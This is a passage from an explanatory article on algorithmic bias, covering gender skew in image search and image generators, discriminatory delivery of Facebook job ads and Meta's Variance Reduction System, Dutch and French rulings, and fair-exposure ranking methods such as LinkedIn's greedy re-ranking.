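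Women's share of the pictures was fairly close to their share of the workforce. In an occupation where half the workers are women, Kay and colleagues would expect about 45% of the images to show women, with a margin of error from 39% to 48%. The pictures may also have exaggerated the share of whichever sex was in the majority, although the statistical support for this was weak (p = 0.06). In jobs dominated by men, both tendencies make women rarer in the pictures than at work, while in jobs dominated by women they roughly cancel out.

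The problem includes how men and women are portrayed and where they appear on the page, as well as how many of each are shown. Many of the women in search results for "construction worker" were models in costume, and raters generally found people of an occupation's majority sex more professional-looking and more competent. The Pew Research Center later examined more than 100 occupations and, according to Valley News, typically found the first man in second place on the page and the first woman in fourth.

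Kay and colleagues then tested whether such pages change what people believe. Participants estimated the percentage of women in various occupations. Two weeks later they saw a set of up to eight pictures in which the researchers had altered the proportion of women, and immediately estimated again. The fitted formula was

new estimate = 0.07 + 0.80 × old estimate + 0.07 × share of women in the pictures.

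Kay and colleagues describe a shift of about 7% in people's estimates of the share of women in an occupation after they see image search results. This is the difference, in percentage points, between seeing only men and seeing only women. Someone who first put the share at 30% would estimate about 33% after seeing a page with two women in eight pictures, and about 37% after seeing a page with six. The effect is real but small, and people's estimates were quite accurate before they saw any pictures.

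In a larger experiment, reported in Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues' *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), 423 Americans looked up occupations on Google Images or Google News, or searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. The participants then rated each occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Those who had searched for images of occupations gave ratings on average 0.06 further from neutral than the other groups did. Searching for text on Google News made no detectable difference. Neither experiment shows the effect of seeing such pages for years, which is mostly what people who worry about stereotypes have in mind.

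### Two kinds of harm

An employer who searches for an applicant's name and sees an ad reading "Arrested?" may not call back. Scholars would call this an allocative harm, meaning a harm to what a person gets. When a search for "construction worker" returns a model in a hard hat, nobody loses a job, but the picture harms how others see a group and perhaps how its members see their own prospects. This is usually called representational harm.

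The arrest advertisements could both deprive applicants of job offers and demean a group, but Sweeney measured only what appeared on the page, and nobody knows how many applicants lost an offer because of them. The difference between these harms also affects remedies. A rejected applicant can compare selection rates and sue, but when search results make a group look ridiculous, there are no selection rates to compare and usually no individual member has a legal claim.

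### The mirror defence

*Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), by the information scholar Safiya Umoja Noble, is mainly about how search results portray groups. In 2010 Noble searched Google for "black girls", hoping to find things to interest her stepdaughter and nieces. The top result was a pornographic site. By August 2012 Google had moved pornography lower in the results for that search, but searches for Latina and Asian girls still produced it.

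Noble argues that the public treats Google as a neutral source of information, like a library, when it is an advertising company with commercial reasons for what it puts first. After each scandal, Google apologises for a glitch and fixes the results for that one search phrase, but leaves the business that produced them unchanged. On this view, racist and sexist results are a regular product of the system. Noble wants governments to regulate and break up companies like Google, and the public to treat information as a public good.

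Her evidence is a small number of searches that she picked because their results were bad. They prove that the harm occurred but not how common it was. Google changed the results for "black girls", but a company that fixes mistakes when it hears of them would have done the same. However, Google left the results for similar groups as they were, which fits her account better than the idea of an isolated error.

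The standard reply is that search results reflect what people write and click on, so anyone who dislikes the results should blame society. A United Nations campaign once relied on much the same idea, displaying Google's sexist search suggestions as evidence of attitudes towards women. Noble objected that this blamed users and excused the search engine.

Some evidence suggests that search results reflect stereotypes people already hold. Kay and colleagues found that people asked to choose a picture of an occupation for a business presentation preferred one that matched the occupation's majority sex, so a search engine that learns from users' choices would learn to show such pictures. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 2,500 people which sex they associated with each of almost 3,000 social categories, and Google's images were only slightly more male than the answers. The images came most often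 from personal blogs.

The images reflect the workforce, and what people write, less well. On the scale from −1 to 1, 685 occupations averaged 0.08 in US labour statistics and 0.15 in Google's images, which correspond to 54% and 57.5% men if every occupation has equal weight. Text from Google News associated the same occupations about equally with men and women. The text measure is based on how words occur together, not how many people appear, so its scale is not quite the same, but the results held when the researchers rescaled it in other ways.

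A search engine also differs from a mirror because its earlier results partly shape its later ones. Douglas Guilbeault told Stanford University (2024) that when people click on, download or upload pictures of female nurses, similar pictures become more likely to appear in later searches. This feedback adds to the position effect.

Even if search results reflected the world perfectly, that would not settle who is responsible for them. Google could change the results for "black girls", and did. When a company can change a page of results, leaving it alone is also a decision, though it may be a reasonable one.

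### Which world should the page match?

Kay and colleagues set out three options for image search but declined to choose among them. Designers could accept or exaggerate the stereotype, match the labour statistics, or show men and women in equal numbers. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), Sean Munson, one of Kay's co-authors, said he hoped designers would at least make "conscious choices".

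Requiring search results to match the world seems the safest rule, and it would have been enough to condemn the arrest advertisements, which appeared whether or not the company held a record. The rule is harder to apply to groups. The US labour statistics have no single entry for "cleaner", and women make up about 29% of janitors but about 89% of housekeeping cleaners. Accurate results can also look like exclusion when a page shows only a few pictures. About 4% of American construction labourers are women, so ten pictures drawn at random from that workforce would include no woman about two times in three. No statistic can determine the right results for "black girls".

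Showing the world as it should be could help a girl who is wondering whether engineering is for people like her. But it would misinform someone who wants to know how many engineers are women, and the company would have to decide what the world should be. Users may mind this less than designers fear. Kay and colleagues found that users rated stereotyped results higher, but the researchers expected little loss from balanced results if the pictures of both sexes looked equally professional.

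The remaining standard is what the searcher wants, which a search engine normally tries to satisfy. This standard leaves out everyone except the searcher. Some of the people who typed "black girls" surely did want pornography, but they could have added a word to the search, while the girls whom the results describe can do nothing about what appears.

These cases call for different standards. Statements about a named person should be true. For pictures of an occupation, matching the labour statistics is a sensible default, because it requires only a small change and the company can defend it to anyone. When a search names a group, the company has to use editorial judgment, and it should admit that it is doing so.

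### Pictures made to order

An image generator makes a new picture from a written request instead of choosing among existing photographs. The distortions in recent tests are much larger than those Kay and colleagues found in search. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) requested 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, without mentioning sex, from four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models. Compared with US labour statistics, the four versions under-represented women by 20 to 31 percentage points on average. Women make up 48% of American scientists, but between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures. They make up 82% of American social workers, but as few as 22% of those in the pictures.

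The share of men did not fall steadily in newer versions of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 77% of the pictures from the two oldest versions, 81% from the next, SDXL, and 70% from the newest, SD 3 Medium. The SDXL result is somewhat less certain because Gupta and Brown ran every version at 512 by 512 pixels, and SDXL's developers designed it for larger images. All four models are well behind the best current generators. In a small comparison covering five occupations, men appeared in 68.5% of the pictures from OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and 84.5% of those from the Stable Diffusion models.

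*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covered 75 professions and found a pattern closer to image search. The generators exaggerated the share of men in jobs associated with men but came close to the labour statistics in jobs associated with women.

Developers can offer the mirror defence here too, since they train these systems on pictures from the web. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) provides a good test of this defence by comparing two image generators' output with Finnish workforce figures. In occupations where women hold between 40% and 60% of the jobs, Ideogram showed women in 48% of its pictures and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in 3%. Society cannot explain that difference, so the developers must have chosen different data, training or ways of rewriting users' requests.

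Attempts to correct stereotypes in generated images can overshoot. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared plain requests with requests worded to encourage diversity. Grok-2's image generator produced ten men when asked plainly for a chief executive and ten women when given the altered wording. The same happened with software engineers, while nurses were all women under both wordings. Ten pictures per request is a tiny sample, but a switch from all men to all women is hard to attribute to chance.

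Google had a more public failure in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot responded to requests for pictures of German soldiers of 1943 by showing some who were Black or Asian. Google stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

### From a stereotype to a score

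Most of these tests compare men and women without considering other traits. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) looked at sex and age together in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. In nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, women appeared younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. Nine language models had the same association. According to Stanford University (2025), the researchers criticised companies for relying on simple filtering. A filter that checks only for equal numbers of men and women would pass a page on which every woman is 25 and every man is 50.

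In a search experiment, participants who had not looked at pictures of occupations guessed that a job's workers were about two years younger if they thought the job was mostly done by women. Among participants who had looked, the age gap linked to the sex of the person pictured was about ten months wider. Participants picked their own pictures, however, so their existing beliefs may account for some of the increase.

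A language model can turn such an association into a decision, because it can both describe applicants and grade them. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, write almost 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. The applicants it invented for women's names were on average 1.6 years younger and had almost a year less experience than those it invented for men's names. ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men.

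The extra benefit of age for men was about 0.04 points per year on a 100-point scale, or less than half a point over a decade. A difference that small could still decide who gets an interview when applicants are nearly tied. The résumés also differed in more than the name, because ChatGPT had given the men more experience. Researchers have since run a cleaner test on résumé screeners by changing only the name.

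## Job advertisements on Facebook: discrimination that no advertiser asked for

Latanya Sweeney had studied other companies' advertisements, so she could not tell whether Instant Checkmate, the public or Google had caused the pattern she found. Later researchers bought their own advertisements, many of them for jobs and many on Facebook. They found that an employer could ask Facebook to show a job advertisement to both men and women and still reach an audience that was 90% male.

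The advertiser and the platform both decide who sees an advertisement on a social network. The advertiser does the targeting. It describes the people it wants to reach by place, age or interests, or uploads a list of names. The platform then chooses which of those people see the ad, a step called ad delivery. Delivery matters because budgets are small. If 100,000 users fit the description and the budget pays for 2,000 views, Facebook picks who gets them.

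The first scandal was over targeting. In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race, and its reporters later found similar options for age and sex. An employer who ticks a box to exclude women is discriminating in a way that courts would recognise. But the delivery of an advertisement can be discriminatory even when the employer has not chosen to exclude anyone.

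### How an auction picks an audience

When someone opens Facebook, the company runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will click, or do whatever else the advertiser is paying for. The quality score rates the ad's picture and text. Advertisers generally set only a budget and leave the bidding to Meta, Facebook's owner, so Meta's software calculates the bid as well as the other two numbers, and the advertiser sees none of the three.

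Suppose an employer targets men and women equally with a job ad and bids $2 a click. The software predicts that 12 in 1,000 men and 8 in 1,000 women will click on it, and the quality score adds $4 per thousand views for both. In the auction, a thousand views are then worth 2 × 12 + 4 = $28 for men and 2 × 8 + 4 = $20 for women. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $40, the job ad wins 70% of its auctions for men and 50% of those for women. With 1,000 of each online, 700 men and 500 women see the ad, so its audience is 58% male. This can happen even if the software has no data on users' sex, because browsing histories contain many proxies for it.

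Prices can have the same effect even when men and women click equally often and no person or program has guessed who wants the job. If everyone clicks at a rate of 10 in 1,000, a thousand views are worth $24. If shops compete harder for women's attention, rival bids might range up to $48 for women but only $40 for men. The job ad then wins 60% of the auctions for men and 50% for women, so a fifth more men than women see it.

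### Ruling out the other explanations

A skewed audience therefore proves little until its cause is known. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) lists the possible causes. The advertiser may have targeted one group, or chosen an objective, such as clicks, that some groups meet more often than others. More men than women may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have bid more to reach women. The platform's own program may also have rated the ad as better suited to men. Four studies between 2015 and 2021 examined most of these possibilities.

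Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta published the first of these studies in 2015. They ran 1,000 simulated browsers, told Google that half belonged to men and half to women, and sent them all to the same job sites. Then they counted the ads that Google placed on a news page. An ad for a coaching service that promised jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. The two groups behaved alike, so their browsing could not explain the gap. But the researchers had not placed the ad themselves, so they could not tell why it went mostly to men. The coaching service might have asked for men, or other advertisers might have outbid it for women.

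Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ruled out the first possibility by running an ad themselves. The ad promoted careers in science and technology in 191 countries with gender-neutral targeting, and about 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women doesn't explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker attributed it to price. Advertisers pay more to reach young women, so a program that spends a fixed budget as cheaply as it can will show the ad to more men.

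Price alone would make an ad for a supermarket job lose women at the same rate as an ad for a forestry job. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested whether the ads themselves also affect who sees them, by running different ads at the same time with the same budget and target audience. Competition and the mix of people online affect all such ads alike, so any difference in their audiences has to come from the ads. In the most extreme cases, ads for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black.

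The researchers tested whether the program had learned whom to show each ad to from the first viewers' clicks. They ran ads with pictures so nearly transparent that people saw a blank space, although software could still read them. Delivery was skewed in much the same way as with visible pictures, so Facebook's program must have classified each picture and predicted its audience before anyone had reacted to it. Price also affected delivery, since campaigns with small budgets reached a larger share of men.

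Most people who work in lumber are men, so Facebook could still reasonably argue that perhaps more of the men in the audience were qualified, and that the program was matching people to work they could do. American law would give this argument some weight, because Title VII lets an employer state a preference based on a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning a qualification the job really requires.

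Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 audit to test this defence. They paired ads for real jobs that require the same skills at companies whose workforces differ in gender. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, for example, but most Domino's drivers are men and most Instacart drivers are women. If a program considers only qualifications, the two ads should reach the same mix of men and women.

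Some difference will arise by chance, so the pair needs a significance test. If women make up a share p₁ of the n₁ people who see one ad and p₂ of the n₂ who see the other, and p is their share of both audiences together, the usual test computes

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ).

When delivery is really equal, Z exceeds 1.64 only one time in twenty. If women are 45% of the Instacart audience and 40% of the Domino's audience, and each ad has 3,000 viewers, Z is 3.9 and chance is a poor explanation for the gap. With 300 viewers each, Z is 1.2 and the same gap could plausibly be due to chance.

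On Facebook the audit found a statistically significant skew between paired ads, which differences in qualification could not justify. On LinkedIn, the professional network, it found none. LinkedIn did not report the sex of an ad's viewers, so the researchers had to build audiences in which a viewer's location revealed it. Failing to find a skew is weaker evidence than finding one, but the result does suggest that a large platform can deliver job ads without sorting them by sex as Facebook did. (LinkedIn had also changed how it ranked candidates for recruiters, which is a separate system.)

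The pairing cannot rule out one explanation, which is that men may be more interested in working for Domino's. Facebook could say that it shows people what they are likely to click on. That may well be true, but interest is not a qualification, and a woman who never sees the vacancy cannot show interest in it. It is less clear whether Facebook would be liable, because it is unsettled whether Title VII covers advertising platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms from liability for what advertisers publish, though Imana and colleagues cite a legal analysis arguing that this protection may not apply where the platform's own algorithm produces the skew.

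### Limits on targeting, then on delivery

The first remedy was a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups, under which Facebook stopped letting American advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. It also modified Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. Sapiezynski and colleagues later found that the modified tool still produced biased audiences.

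These limits could not have changed the results of the 2019 experiment, because its targeting was already neutral. If anything, they gave Facebook more influence over who sees an ad, since an advertiser who may not choose by sex has to accept whatever mix of men and women the auction produces.

The US government also challenged how Facebook delivered ads. Its housing department charged Facebook under the Fair Housing Act in March 2019, and in June 2022 the Department of Justice sued Meta and settled on the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that Meta denied any wrongdoing. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, roughly half a minute of its revenue that year. Reuters (2022) reported that this was the highest penalty the law allowed. More importantly, Meta promised to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the people who saw a housing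 ad more closely resemble the people eligible to see it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, this was the first time a court had overseen Meta's ad targeting and delivery.

The agreement covered only housing. Meta (2023) said it would extend the system to job and credit ads in the United States over the following year, but this extension was voluntary and had no enforceable targets.

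### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta first needs a baseline. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that time, so someone who is on Instagram all day counts for more than someone who looks in once a week. The result is an eligible ratio for each group. Once the ad is running, Meta computes a delivery ratio, the group's share of the views so far. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

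variance = ½ Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |.

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men receive 0.4 of the views and women 0.6, the variance is ½(|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1. This means a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men for the split to match the eligible audience.

Meta takes sex from users' profiles. It does not ask Americans their race, so it estimates race from surname and postcode, using figures on how common each surname is in each racial group and on the racial makeup of each area. It uses these data only in aggregate.

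When the latest measurement shows a gap, a program corrects for it in the auction by applying a multiplier that raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for a particular user. The program uses a numerical summary of the user and the variance so far to predict which adjustment will narrow the gap, but it does not receive the user's sex or race.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the adjustments succeed, they have the same effect as using sex and race directly. That seems right, because one program can favour men through proxies for sex, and another can use the same proxies to undo this, even if neither has a column for sex.

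Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance from their baseline stays under a threshold, rather than requiring every ad to match its baseline. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets in a letter to the court.

| Variance at or below | Ads with over 1,000 views, by April 2023 | Ads with over 1,000 views, by December 2023 | Ads with at least 300 views, by December 2023 |
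|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

The 10% threshold is quite loose. The imaginary job ad that reached 700 men and 500 women has a variance of about 8% against an even baseline, so it would pass at 10% and fail at 5%.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked compliance every four months. Meta paid the firm and supplied the totals that Guidehouse used to recalculate the variances. Guidehouse ran no test ads, so it could check Meta's arithmetic much better than Meta's data.

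### What the system did to real ads

When the settlement came out, the civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told ProPublica that feasibility had never been the obstacle to removing algorithmic bias. "It's a question of will," he said. The 2025 evaluation by Imana and colleagues suggests that the choice of what to measure also matters.

The settlement measures variance by views rather than by people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. Coverage also counts every ad equally, whether it has a thousand views or a million. In a sample of some 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 10% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. The evaluation shows that the targets would permit this, but not that Meta did it.

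A third gap concerns levelling down, which means making groups equal by taking from the better-off group without giving to the other. For the imaginary job ad, raising the bid for women from $2 to $3 makes a thousand of their views worth $28, and 700 women and 700 men see the ad. Cutting the bid for men to $1.33 instead makes a thousand of their views worth $20, and 500 of each see it. Both changes bring the variance to zero, but the second shows the ad to 200 fewer men and no additional women.

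Imana and colleagues ran the same ad twice, once with the system and once without. They could not do this with real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them, which turns the system on. Instead, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service, and declared one copy of each as housing. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget, with an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records and balanced by race and sex. They ran three pairs per ad for each of the two traits, 36 pairs in all.

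Variance was lower with the system. All 18 ads without it were more than 10% away from the baseline by race. With it, all 18 were within 10%, and 15 were within 5%. There was less to correct by sex, because 15 of 18 ads were already within 5% without the system.

One weakness of this test is its baseline. Meta does not publish it, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that the system had adjusted. Those ads are almost bound to be close to their own average. But the change in who saw the ads does not depend on the estimate. The hair product's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system and about 43% to 44% Black with it, so the system clearly had an effect.

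It also made the ads less effective. On average, the adjusted copies reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached, though these are nearly the same finding when the budget is fixed. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less than they would have without the system, which is known as levelling down. The researchers used separate audiences to keep the two copies from bidding against each other, so the copies may have faced different competition from other advertisers. The three repetitions reduce this problem but do not remove it.

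The most important result for job ads comes from a smaller test, in which the researchers declared the hair-product ad as an employment ad and then as a credit ad. Its audience stayed 55% to 60% Black, much closer to the result with no system than to the result for housing, and its variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one ad, run three times in each category, and the ad was not really for a job. Still, it is the best outside evidence on Meta's voluntary extension, and it suggests that the extension did little.

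### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a much simpler method. They split $20 into four $5 campaigns aimed at white men, white women, Black men and Black women. These campaigns generally reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person, than a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, and the researchers did not offer the method as a finished solution. But the result shows that the extra cost came from Meta's design and was not necessary to meet the settlement's goal.

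An American employer cannot adopt the method, because platforms do not let advertisers target job ads by sex. That rule stops employers from excluding women, but it also stops them from setting aside money to reach women. Meta could split budgets on the employer's behalf, with the data it already uses to measure variance, but it would then be using sex and race openly. The two prohibitions on discrimination conflict here again, and a court might dislike the open method more than the hidden one, even if the open method works better.

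Government campaigns have more freedom. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes work with a US state agency advertising a website for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google had been showing the ads more often to users it labelled male. Splitting the budget only between "male" and "female" users would have left out everyone whose sex Google had not inferred, a group that probably includes more poor and non-binary people. Corpus and Koenecke therefore gave these unknown users a share of the budget. The skew fell, and the cost was between those of ordinary delivery and a strict split.

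Splitting a budget was cheaper than Meta's system, but it still cost more than letting the auction run. When one group is more expensive to reach, someone has to pay for equal delivery, and under Meta's system the advertiser did.

### After June 2026

The settlement lasted four years. The U.S. Department of Justice gave the end date as 27 June 2026 in its 2023 letter, and the court had jurisdiction only until then. The settlement does not appear to have been extended. The government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations expired at the same time, so the government could in principle bring a new case about later conduct. That seems unlikely for now, since President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to disparate-impact enforcement.

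It is unclear whether the VRS is still running. In a paper for a conference in late June 2026, days before the term ended, Corpus and Koenecke described it as operating. Meta's instructions for developers mention audience restrictions for housing and job ads, but those limit targeting and are not evidence about delivery. Meta may well have kept the VRS, since it had already built it. No court order now requires Meta to use it, and none ever required it for job ads.

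The public record had become sparse before then. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The department last revised the page in January 2025.

Private groups have turned to local law. In July 2025 a court in Washington, D.C. let the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, proceed with a claim that Meta delivers college ads according to race. The decision does not establish that the claim is true. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* presents the decision as a model for other states.

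### The Dutch and French rulings

In Europe, the complaints were about jobs from the start. The London campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to advertise real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using neutral wording and pictures. In its British test in 2021, 96% of the people shown an ad for mechanics were men, and 95% of those shown one for nursery nurses were women. Tests in the Netherlands and France gave similar results.

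These were cruder experiments than the American audits. They did not compare jobs that required the same qualifications, so they cannot separate the effect of the program's predictions from differences in training, interest or price. That matters less for a claim of indirect discrimination, because once the complainant has shown a gap, the company has to justify it. Also, only Meta could have produced evidence about the cause.

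Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In February 2025 the institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users and had failed in its duty of care towards them. It did not find discrimination by age, although the complainants had presented evidence of it. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

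In an October 2026 interview, Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor, a lawyer for Bureau Clara Wichmann, said Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses sex, along with age, interests and location, to decide who sees which ad. If so, the algorithm had little need for proxies for sex, and the case is closer to direct discrimination than the American audits could show from outside. Bannor also said no large technology company had previously had to answer under a European country's equal treatment law. This account comes from the winning side, but the reasoning in the case applies well beyond Facebook, because any platform that delivers job ads by predicted interest could face the same complaint.

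France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to correct the problem. Meta said it disagreed with the decision. Neither body can fine a company or order it to change its software, so their rulings mainly bring publicity and support for a later lawsuit. The French deadline passed early in 2026. No lawsuit, fine or announced change to how Meta delivers job ads appears to have followed in either country by October, when Anadolu Ajansı published its interview.

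Meta has rebuilt the part of the auction at issue in these disputes, and now uses one large model, GEM, to predict responses to ads across all its apps. Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, reports that by Meta's figures clicks also rose by 12%. Better predictions of who will click do not make delivery more equal, and may make it less equal where men and women do respond differently to a vacancy. If GEM has learned to associate mechanics' jobs with men, that association can now affect delivery on every app. Outsiders can still test for it as researchers did in 2021, by buying ads for two similar jobs and comparing who sees them.

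## Ranking job candidates at LinkedIn: how to share out attention fairly

When researchers tested LinkedIn's job advertisements in 2021, they found none of the skew by sex that they found on Facebook. LinkedIn also sells recruiters a search engine for finding candidates. A recruiter enters a job title, some skills and a location, and gets a ranked list of members who match. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) cites LinkedIn's figures that more than 5.7 million people recruit with its tools and that employers hire seven people through them every minute. Because of the position effect, a member's position on the list largely determines whether anybody considers them.

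### Six applicants with almost the same score

Search engines traditionally sort results by how likely each is to be relevant, since that order serves the searcher best. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, thought this order was fine for library books but doubtful for people, who have a stake in where they appear. Their example has six applicants for a software job, three men and three women. Each has a relevance score, and a score of 0.79 means that 79% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant.

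Exposure is the share of attention that an applicant can expect from a place on the list. Singh and Joachims used a curve that is common in research on search engines:

exposure at rank j = 1 / log₂(1 + j).

| Rank | Applicant | Score | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | man | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | man | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | woman | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | woman | 0.78 | 0.39 |
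| 6 | woman | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The women score about 4% lower than the men but get 45% less exposure. Singh and Joachims state the loss as 30%, but their formula gives 45%. They note in a footnote that the whole gap in scores might come from 3% of employers being prejudiced against women.

The curve is a convention, and a company that has measured how far down its recruiters read can use that data instead. If recruiters stop reading sooner than the curve assumes, the women get an even smaller share of the attention.

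### What a fair share would be

One possible aim is to share exposure in proportion to group size, so that the average man and the average woman get the same amount. No fixed order of these six people achieves that exactly, but a lottery between orders can. If half the employers see the men first and half see the women first, both groups have an average exposure of 0.55. Singh and Joachims found a better lottery by solving for the probability that each applicant lands in each place, making the mixture of lists as useful as possible while keeping average exposure equal. Their lottery made the list about 0.4% less useful to employers.

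The rule makes the lists only slightly less useful to the employer because the six candidates have nearly equal scores. Singh and Joachims point out that if the women had scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule would produce the same lists, and roughly every second candidate would be useless to the employer.

The second aim is exposure in proportion to merit, with the score standing for merit:

men's exposure / men's average score = women's exposure / women's average score.

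In the example, this gives the men an average of 0.56 and the women 0.54. Singh and Joachims call the condition a "disparate treatment constraint", an unfortunate name because the legal term means something else.

Both rules compare groups, so an individual can still do badly under either. For example, the third woman may always appear below the first. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) compare individuals instead. They accept that no single list can give people attention in proportion to their scores, so they require this over a series of lists. Total attention divided by total score should be the same for every person.

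If two applicants who score 0.51 and 0.49 always appear together, the curve above gives the first place 61% of the attention and the second 39%. After one search, the higher scorer has ten percentage points more attention than the score justifies, so the program swaps the two in the next search. In the long run, the higher scorer comes first about 54% of the time. The operator also limits how far any one list may depart from the order of the scores, so that nobody gets a very poor list for the sake of the average.

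*What's in a Query* (2025) considers the same idea for a stream of different searches. Adding up a person's attention across these searches is harder to defend, because coming first in a search for a receptionist does little to make up for coming tenth in a search for an office manager.

The real disagreement is over how much to trust the scores. Sharing out attention by merit makes sense only if the scores measure merit, and both papers assume that they do. Singh and Joachims work with true relevance, while admitting that a real system has only estimates. Biega and colleagues treat the system's score as the best available stand-in for worth. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of these methods, prudently puts the word "deserve" in quotation marks. If a program has learned from past hiring to lower every woman's score by a tenth, the merit rule gives women a tenth less attention, and the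 ranking still counts as fair under that rule.

That kind of error doesn't affect equal exposure for groups, because the rule ignores the difference between the groups' average scores. It still relies on the scores to rank the women against one another. When the operator suspects bias but cannot correct it, Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone the same attention whatever their score. This protects people best against bad scores but helps the recruiter least. The choice makes little difference for Singh and Joachims's six applicants, but it matters when the groups' scores are far apart, which is also when people are most likely to dispute the scores.

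### LinkedIn's minimum for each group

LinkedIn's engineers chose a rule that counts people and leaves exposure out. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe it. The target is the share of each sex among all the members who match the recruiter's search. If 40% of them are women, about 40% of the top results should be women, and this should hold at every length, because a recruiter may stop reading anywhere. For a group with share *p*, the rule is

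⌊p × k⌋ ≤ number from the group in the top k ≤ ⌈p × k⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding down and rounding up. With 40% women, the top five must include exactly two women, and the top seven may include two or three.

A "greedy" algorithm fills the list from the top, settling each place before moving to the next. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm takes that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the best remaining candidate from any group still under its maximum. The example below uses an invented list of six men (M1 to M6) and four women (W1 to W4).

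| Place | Order by score | Women required so far | LinkedIn's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 (0.95) | 0 | M1 |
| 2 | M2 (0.93) | 0 | M2 |
| 3 | M3 (0.90) | 1 | W1 |
| 4 | M4 (0.88) | 1 | M3 |
| 5 | W1 (0.86) | 2 | W2 |
| 6 | M5 (0.84) | 2 | M4 |
| 7 | W2 (0.80) | 2 | M5 |
| 8 | M6 (0.77) | 3 | W3 |
| 9 | W3 (0.74) | 3 | M6 |
| 10 | W4 (0.70) | 4 | W4 |

At the third place, the minimum for women rises to one and the list has no women yet, so W1 moves up from fifth. At the fourth place, every minimum is already met, so the place goes to M3, who has the best remaining score. If the recruiter interviews four people, W1 gets an interview instead of M4.

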